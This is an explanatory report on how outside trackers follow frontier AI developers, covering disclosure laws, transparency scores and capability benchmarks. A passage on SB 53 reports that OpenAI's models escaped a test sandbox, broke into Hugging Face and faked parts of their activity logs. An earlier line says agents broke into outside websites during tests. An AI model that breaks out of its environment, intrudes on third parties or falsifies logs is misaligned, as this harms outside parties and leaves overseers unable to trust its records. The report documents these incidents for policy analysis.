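# Tracking frontier AI development at the US companies and Google DeepMind: methods, limits and use in arguments about safety

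## The companies, the people who follow them, and what they look for

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train such models, and they disclose only part of what they do. Outsiders piece together the rest from announcements, test results, financial filings, job advertisements and staff remarks. A tracker is any outside person or organization that follows the developers systematically, such as a research institute, government tester, journalist or campaign group.

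### The five developers

People who track frontier AI focus mostly on five developers. Four are based in the United States, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, is based in London and has an American owner.

| Developer | Owner | Seat | Strongest public model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and staff, with Microsoft a large shareholder; a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has control | San Francisco | GPT-6.2 Astra |
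| Anthropic | Founders, staff and investors, among them Amazon and Google | San Francisco | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, the parent company of Google | London | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Menlo Park, California | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | Starbase, Texas | Grok 4.7 |

A developer's strongest model is often not its latest. Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google was giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, after a long wait for a new model at the top of its range. Four weeks later, Kavukcuoglu, a Google executive, presented Carbon as the company's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Developers, businesses and consumers got Carbon on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The cheaper Gemini 4 Neon followed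 eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), and EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists a further model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Anyone who compared Neon with a rival's best model would misjudge where Google stands.

Meta's releases follow a similar pattern. Its Superintelligence Labs launched the Muse family in April 2026 with *Introducing Muse Spark*. In *Muse Wonder*, published on October 12, 2026, Meta described two models as its most capable. Four weeks later it released its smallest model, Muse Ember.

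SpaceXAI is awkward to follow, partly because its name has changed. Elon Musk folded his AI company xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, and Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI* (2026) dates the resulting division to May 6, 2026. In October, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that Musk would rename it SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence". Some news outlets still use xAI, so searching for only one name misses some coverage.

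The division has released its models, all named Grok, in quick succession, but Grok 5 is late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered Grok 4.5 in July, the first release since SpaceX listed its shares and bought the coding startup Cursor. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", after Anthropic's Opus line. Grok 4.7 followed in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not appeared by early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same article reports that Musk, when asked in November, said the coming Grok 4.8 could not beat Claude Opus 5.5. "Opus-class" is therefore a weak description, because its meaning changes whenever Anthropic releases a new Opus model.

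People who follow frontier AI usually look at Chinese developers as a comparison. Many of these developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that, on one of its measures of cyber capability, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

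### Terms that recur

Training is the process that produces a model. In pretraining, the developer feeds a very large body of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it predicts the data well. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported Musk's November 10 remark that Grok 4.8 had just moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Testers had several versions of it within four weeks, so an outsider may have little time between hearing of a model and encountering it.

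Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to research, train and run its models. Some chips provide more of it than others, so trackers convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they come to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

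A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers give different models the same test. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards; some companies call it a "model card". In a safety framework, which is broader and lasts longer, the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

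Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model within the company, often before release and sometimes without any release. It matters most when the model is used for AI research. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. A company has a little of it if its models write test code, and a good deal more if they plan and run experiments on their successors.

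### Who does the tracking

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute funded mostly by philanthropic grants. It also takes commissions, including one from OpenAI for a mathematics benchmark. Its databases cover model releases, compute, staff, funding and revenue, and it archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings daily. Epoch's researchers work almost entirely from outside the companies, so they can estimate what a company spends on chips but cannot examine a model that is only available internally.

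METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what models can do on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. Some developers give METR access to models before release, on terms they have agreed to, which lets it see more than Epoch does.

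Governments test models too. The UK AI Security Institute is part of, and funded by, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and voluntary agreements give its staff early access to some models. Its smaller US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some of the large companies' models, according to a September Associated Press story, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Government testers can handle secret material on weapons or hacking that a nonprofit cannot, and they may keep some of their findings from the public.

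Two other groups grade the companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade their safety practices. Its largest gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and Musk, who now owns one of the companies under review, was an early donor. Researchers at Stanford University, with the university's support, score how much each developer discloses. Both groups rely on public documents and what the companies choose to tell them, so a company may get a low grade because its practices are poor or because it hasn't disclosed good ones.

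Some firms track AI models as a business. One of them, Artificial Analysis, compares models for buyers, and Meta relied on its scores when announcing Muse Ember. Meta wrote in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that Ember matched the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Although the scores came from outside Meta, the costs for Ember were estimates, and Meta chose which comparison to publish.

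Journalists, whose outlets depend on subscriptions and advertising, obtain leaked documents and speak to people in the companies, but they can rarely run a test to confirm what a source tells them. Employees see far more than any outsider, but they can lose their jobs or shares for speaking up. Occasionally one does so anyway. In September 2026, for example, the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a public post and called for a pause in development.

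### Four questions

Most tracking serves one of four questions, and each has answers that would be a reason for concern.

*How capable are the models?* For safety, the absolute level of capability matters more than which company is ahead, though news coverage tends to dwell on the latter. The worry is that a model could give one person the means to do great damage, or could act in ways that its developer cannot stop. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in July 2026 that two tests from her evaluation work, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents finding and exploiting real software vulnerabilities. She added that, without suitable safeguards, this could enable cyberattacks at scale. Defenders need the same skill to find and repair vulnerabilities, so whether a high score on such a test is alarming depends on who can use the model and under what controls.

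*How fast are they improving?* Testing models, fixing their faults and passing laws all take time, and the worry is that capability grows too fast for any of these to keep up. Trackers look hardest for signs of recursive self-improvement, because it could shorten the time between model generations. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That trend can hardly last, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply usage about 4,000 times. Usage is also an input to research, and researchers may use agents twice as much without making twice as many discoveries. The growth is still good evidence that AI research at OpenAI is changing quickly.

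*What resources do the companies have?* A developer's current models reflect past spending, while its new chips and data centers hint at what will come next. A sudden rise in compute would suggest a jump in capability that nobody has prepared for. Concentration is also a concern, because a company with far more compute than its rivals and regulators would be hard for anyone to check. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

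However, a company may not use all the computers it owns. SpaceX disclosed in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Colossus II, the supercomputer on which it trains Grok 5, also supplies computing power to Anthropic. 凤凰网 puts the agreements at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. A tracker who credited the whole machine to SpaceXAI would overstate its computing power and understate Anthropic's. Epoch AI therefore estimates the compute that each developer rents or uses, regardless of who owns the buildings.

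*How careful is the company?* Trackers compare a developer's tests, safeguards and security with what its models can do, and its promises with its conduct. Signs of trouble include releasing a model without the tests that the company's own framework requires, loosening the framework as models approach its limits, and explaining accidents late or badly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside websites during tests. Care is the hardest of the four to measure, because much of it happens out of sight and a company with a long safety document may not follow it.

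How much each answer matters depends on the others. Fast progress may be tolerable at a company with strong safeguards and modest models, but less so at a careless company with a very capable model.

### Why tracking became a public matter in 2026

Until 2026 this work interested mainly specialists and investors. In July of that year, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop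 the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that proves necessary, and presented this as an extension of existing work to monitor frontier model releases. They did not ask for a pause or set a limit on any model. Tracking matters a great deal to this request because no government or company can agree to a pace that nobody can measure.

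The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. None of the first twenty people listed is from SpaceXAI. Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no single participant is willing to leave. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and he wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government joins in. The signatories' inside knowledge of the work is a reason to take their alarm seriously, but they chose to sign, so we can't infer from their number what their colleagues think.

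Two months later, on September 12, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for frontier AI to improve more slowly and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies as a first step, and OpenAI backed him (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). OpenAI also temporarily paused training its most advanced models.

Others doubted the companies' motives. Both were preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of threats to humanity's existence draws attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI in war. President Trump dismissed such talk as a "HOAX" that helps China. OpenAI's representatives argued that if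 the government will not regulate, independent auditors should check the companies' progress.

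## Collecting what the companies publish and what the law requires

Most of the written record on a frontier developer comes from the developer itself, in its system cards, safety framework, risk reports, research papers and investor filings. Only the investor filings contain figures that an outside auditor has to check. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to make parts of this record compulsory, with deadlines and fines.

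### Building a file on one developer

A tracker usually starts by noting a model's exact name and version. They then search the developer's website, its code repositories and regulators' sites, and save a dated copy of everything they find, because companies edit and remove pages.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) tested how much of this search an AI agent can do. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, team members and an agent built on Claude 4 looked separately for the same 100 pieces of information. On average, the agent found information the people had missed for 13 of the 100 and missed information they had found for 8. It did best with policies scattered over many web pages and worst with facts buried in long technical documents. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its results. A small team can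 use an agent to search many web pages, but its members should still read the system cards themselves.

A system card usually gives results on capability tests and on tests for dangerous skills, but many cards omit basic facts about the model. Wan and colleagues gave Google, OpenAI and xAI no points for information such as a model's size and architecture. The developer chooses which results to publish, and any outside testers can vouch only for their own tests.

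Under a safety framework, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and also judges whether a model has reached them. Few frameworks specify what evidence would decide a borderline case. In 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had published thresholds, and xAI was one of the six that had not.

A risk report covers the models a developer is using at the time, including inside the company, so it can cover systems that have no system card. Developers may redact passages, and outside reviewers can judge the redactions only if the developer shows them the full text.

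Research papers give more detail on methods, though often for older or smaller models than the ones a company sells. Some contain facts that appear nowhere else. Anthropic, for instance, has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude. Journals and conferences review some papers, but companies post many directly online. Repeating the companies' capability tests is hard because only two of the 13 companies in the index, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't rule out that a model scored well by remembering answers.

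Investor filings cover revenue, capital spending, large contracts and legal risks. They are more dependable than a blog post because a company that misleads investors in them can face lawsuits and penalties. SpaceX, for example, disclosed in its filings that its Colossus II supercomputer also serves Anthropic. But filings contain almost nothing on what models can do or how the company tests them, and auditors check the accounts, not the descriptions of technology. Alphabet and Meta report figures for the whole group, so their AI divisions' costs are hard to separate.

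### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates matters for Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which have much bigger owners.

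Outsiders have difficulty applying the compute threshold because it depends on a number that companies seldom publish. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend any changes to the definitions, and it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of internal use. The act sets no minimum standard for these approaches. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

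A large developer must also publish a transparency report, which can form part of the system card, by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the incident would involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. The report must also include basic details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it does not have to cover training compute or training data. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

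Release here means giving a third party the model to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity partners would count if that exception doesn't apply. A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps internal.

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures before passing it. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the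 police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined.

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or report required information, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The last rule gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is small for this industry. Anthropic spends that much on compute about every 13 minutes, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

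The law's first hard case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local (2026) reported that an official from the emergency office told state legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The act's definition of an incident has four parts, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

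The act exempts deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack rather than trying to elicit deception. METR, which investigated the breach, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The case for a compulsory report is therefore stronger than the official's answer implies, although someone would still have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

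California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach, but no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. Outsiders can check that a framework and a transparency report exist and cover the listed topics, but they cannot tell whether a company that reported no incidents had none.

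In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the act's design as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They call the act a first step and want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Judging by the record so far, verification is the weaker part of the design.

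### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now have much the same definitions and document requirements, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so some requirements may still change. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

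Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a similar law that adds an important requirement for independent audits. From 2028, large developers must pay for an audit of their compliance every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. Neither California nor New York requires audits, so Illinois may be the first state where outsiders regularly report to the public on whether developers follow their frameworks.

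The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must publish a summary of their models' training data, which SB 53 does not require, and give the European Commission's AI Office more detailed technical documentation on request. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the company must also assess its risks and report serious incidents to officials, among other duties.

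Companies can demonstrate compliance with the act by following a code of practice written by 13 independent experts. At the end of 2025, Wan and colleagues listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as full signatories and xAI as a partial one. Meta had not signed, so it must demonstrate compliance another way. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it. It may already have influenced what companies write, since Google added harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code names, to its safety framework.

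| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, general-purpose AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
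| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

Only the EU's fines rise with a company's turnover. For a developer with $100 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $3 billion. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use that power.

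### The federal push against state laws

President Trump's administration opposes state regulation of AI. An executive order from late 2025 directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatens to cut their federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warned in August that courts or federal policy might override some state laws.

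A bipartisan draft in Congress of a Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. In California, by contrast, a new state bill would set "speed limits" for AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

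If Congress overrode SB 53, the major developers would probably still publish most of their system cards and frameworks, because they were publishing frameworks before the law required it. But California could no longer punish a developer for misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and its officials would stop receiving the confidential reports.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

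The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by Wan and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the index since 2023. The third edition, from December 2025, is the latest listed on the project's page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

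Each of the 13 companies can earn up to 100 points, one for every indicator it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model and its testing, and 36 concern its use after release. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own reports, and the research team compiled reports on the other six from public material. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

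| Developer | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Not scored | 14 |

One passage of the paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the scores in the table are consistent with the published average. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI tied for last with the image-generation company Midjourney. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, and several that OpenAI did not.

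A high total doesn't necessarily mean good disclosure on safety. All indicators count equally, so publishing a log of changes to a model earns as much as disclosing its training compute. A company can sometimes earn the point by saying it lacks the information and naming whoever holds it. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because their customers ask for such details.

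The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but about half of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba) averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would have been 49, so the full drop overstates any increase in the industry's secrecy.

The remaining nine points are harder to interpret, because the test changed too. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The 2024 edition also covered several companies missing from the 2025 one.

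Companies became less open in some respects. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the companies the researchers approached, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting them. It is well established that disclosure was low in 2025, but not how far it had fallen since 2024.

### Six facts about three models

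For someone worried about safety, a few facts matter more than a total score out of 100. The index provides a baseline for the three leading developers' flagship models of spring 2025. The last column shows whether SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish each fact.

| Fact | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 | Required in public by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | No | No | No |
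| Training data | Very little: 1 of 12 indicators on sources | Little: 3 of 12 | Little: 4 of 12 | No |
| Outside testers hired to assess risk | Named | Named | Not named | Only how far they took part |
| Internal use for research | No indicator | No indicator | No indicator | No; summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
| Test results before safeguards | Partly: tests of how well safeguards work | Partly: tests of how well safeguards work | No such tests disclosed | Results of risk assessments, at an unspecified stage |
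| Date testing ended | No indicator | No indicator | No indicator | No |

Wan and colleagues looked at everything a company had made public, so a "no" in the table means the information wasn't in the system card either. A positive entry may come from another document. All three developers have since released several newer models, and a tracker has to repeat the check on each new model's card.

Test results from before a developer adds safeguards matter because they show what the model could do if someone removed its protections or stole it. The date when testing ended matters because developers can test an early version and then keep training the model, so the published results would describe a weaker system than the one on sale. Neither SB 53's requirements nor the index's criteria include that date. If it isn't in the system card, a tracker can only ask the company.

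## Measuring which company's models are ahead, and by how much

Developers choose which test results go into their system cards, so trackers comparing companies need a common measure. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index, METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and the website Arena ranks models by people's votes. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch AI's index, leading by roughly four months of progress. OpenAI released a new model about a week later.

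### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can only compare models for which it is neither too easy nor too hard. Models from 2023 would fail almost everything on a test that challenges models from 2026. To compare a wider range of models, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (41 as of June 2026) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Joining results from different tests requires some models to have scores on more than one of them. Suppose one model has scores on tests 1 and 2, and another has scores on tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 can be compared directly, and if enough other models have scores on all three tests, those scores show how hard tests 1 and 3 are relative to each other. Examiners use the same technique, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

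Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult on this scale, at 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A steeper test separates similar models better but is useful over a narrower range of capability.

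Epoch AI's software then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores at once. It uses no other information, such as a model's maker, release date or compute. The raw results have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains Epoch AI's recent switch to a method that gives a range of plausible values for each model. The published score is the average of those values, and a 90% interval shows how widely they spread.

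A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and from the developers. It acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and relies on its own tests and the independent leaderboards to dilute the effect.

New results can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. It is not safe to compare scores copied on different dates.

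Scores from the companies' own versions of the index are not comparable either. Anthropic's version adds many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the institute. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses OpenAI's version in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Google DeepMind, one of the companies being compared, helped to design the ECI. It funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and some of its researchers were co-authors. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product to which it holds full rights. There is little sign of favoritism in the rankings, where Google's models held first place for a total of 39 days between September 2024 and November 2026.

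### Time horizons

An ECI score means nothing by itself, whereas METR's time horizon is in hours. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and has skilled people do them to find out how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate drops as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's but uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty.

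A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish its work in much less than 27 hours. It also fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in most jobs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

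METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the doubling time at seven months. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, so the latest figure suggests that the pace has stayed fast but has not increased much. The choice of tasks also affects the results, so horizons are comparable only if they come from the same tasks. When METR changed its task set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different test, reports a horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. That is longer than any horizon METR reported nine months later.

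Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capability is getting harder to measure. Most of the tasks METR used for its first estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. Timing three people on 20 tasks of 27 hours each would take 1,620 hours of skilled work, or about ten months of one person's time.

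Comparing models with humans is also becoming less useful, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher guessed in early 2026 that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that colleagues could create enough tasks to confirm it. The 27-hour figure doesn't test that guess, because it comes from a different and harder set of tasks.

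### Human votes

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, then:

chance that voters prefer model 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 20 points means voters would choose the higher-rated model 53% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. With enough votes, Arena can show that one model is ahead even when most users would hardly notice the difference.

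Artificial Analysis, which compares models for buyers, uses human graders for its test of interactive 3D scenes. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 1318 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2 on this test. If the firm uses the standard Elo scale, graders would prefer Astra's work to Fable's about 57% of the time.

Voting has an advantage over fixed tests because visitors keep bringing new questions, so there is no fixed set of answers to leak. But voters reward a pleasant style and often cannot tell whether a difficult answer is correct. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which scored 133 on the ECI, about 12 points below the leader at the time. Votes on everyday questions are also weak evidence of a model's ability at hacking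 or AI research, the skills that worry safety researchers most.

### Scores in late 2026

The table gives each leading company's best ECI score in August and in the autumn. The August scores come from Epoch AI's data as of September 1 and include 90% intervals. The autumn scores for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, and Google's comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23.

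| Developer | Best score by mid-August 2026 | Score in October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | Claude Fable 5.2: 174 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) | GPT-6 Astra: 169 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 157.1 (155.2 to 159.6) | Gemini 4 Argon: 166 |

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to rank, and Google was clearly behind. Google's best-scoring model at the time came from its cheaper Flash line. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2, which put both companies six to seven points behind Anthropic.

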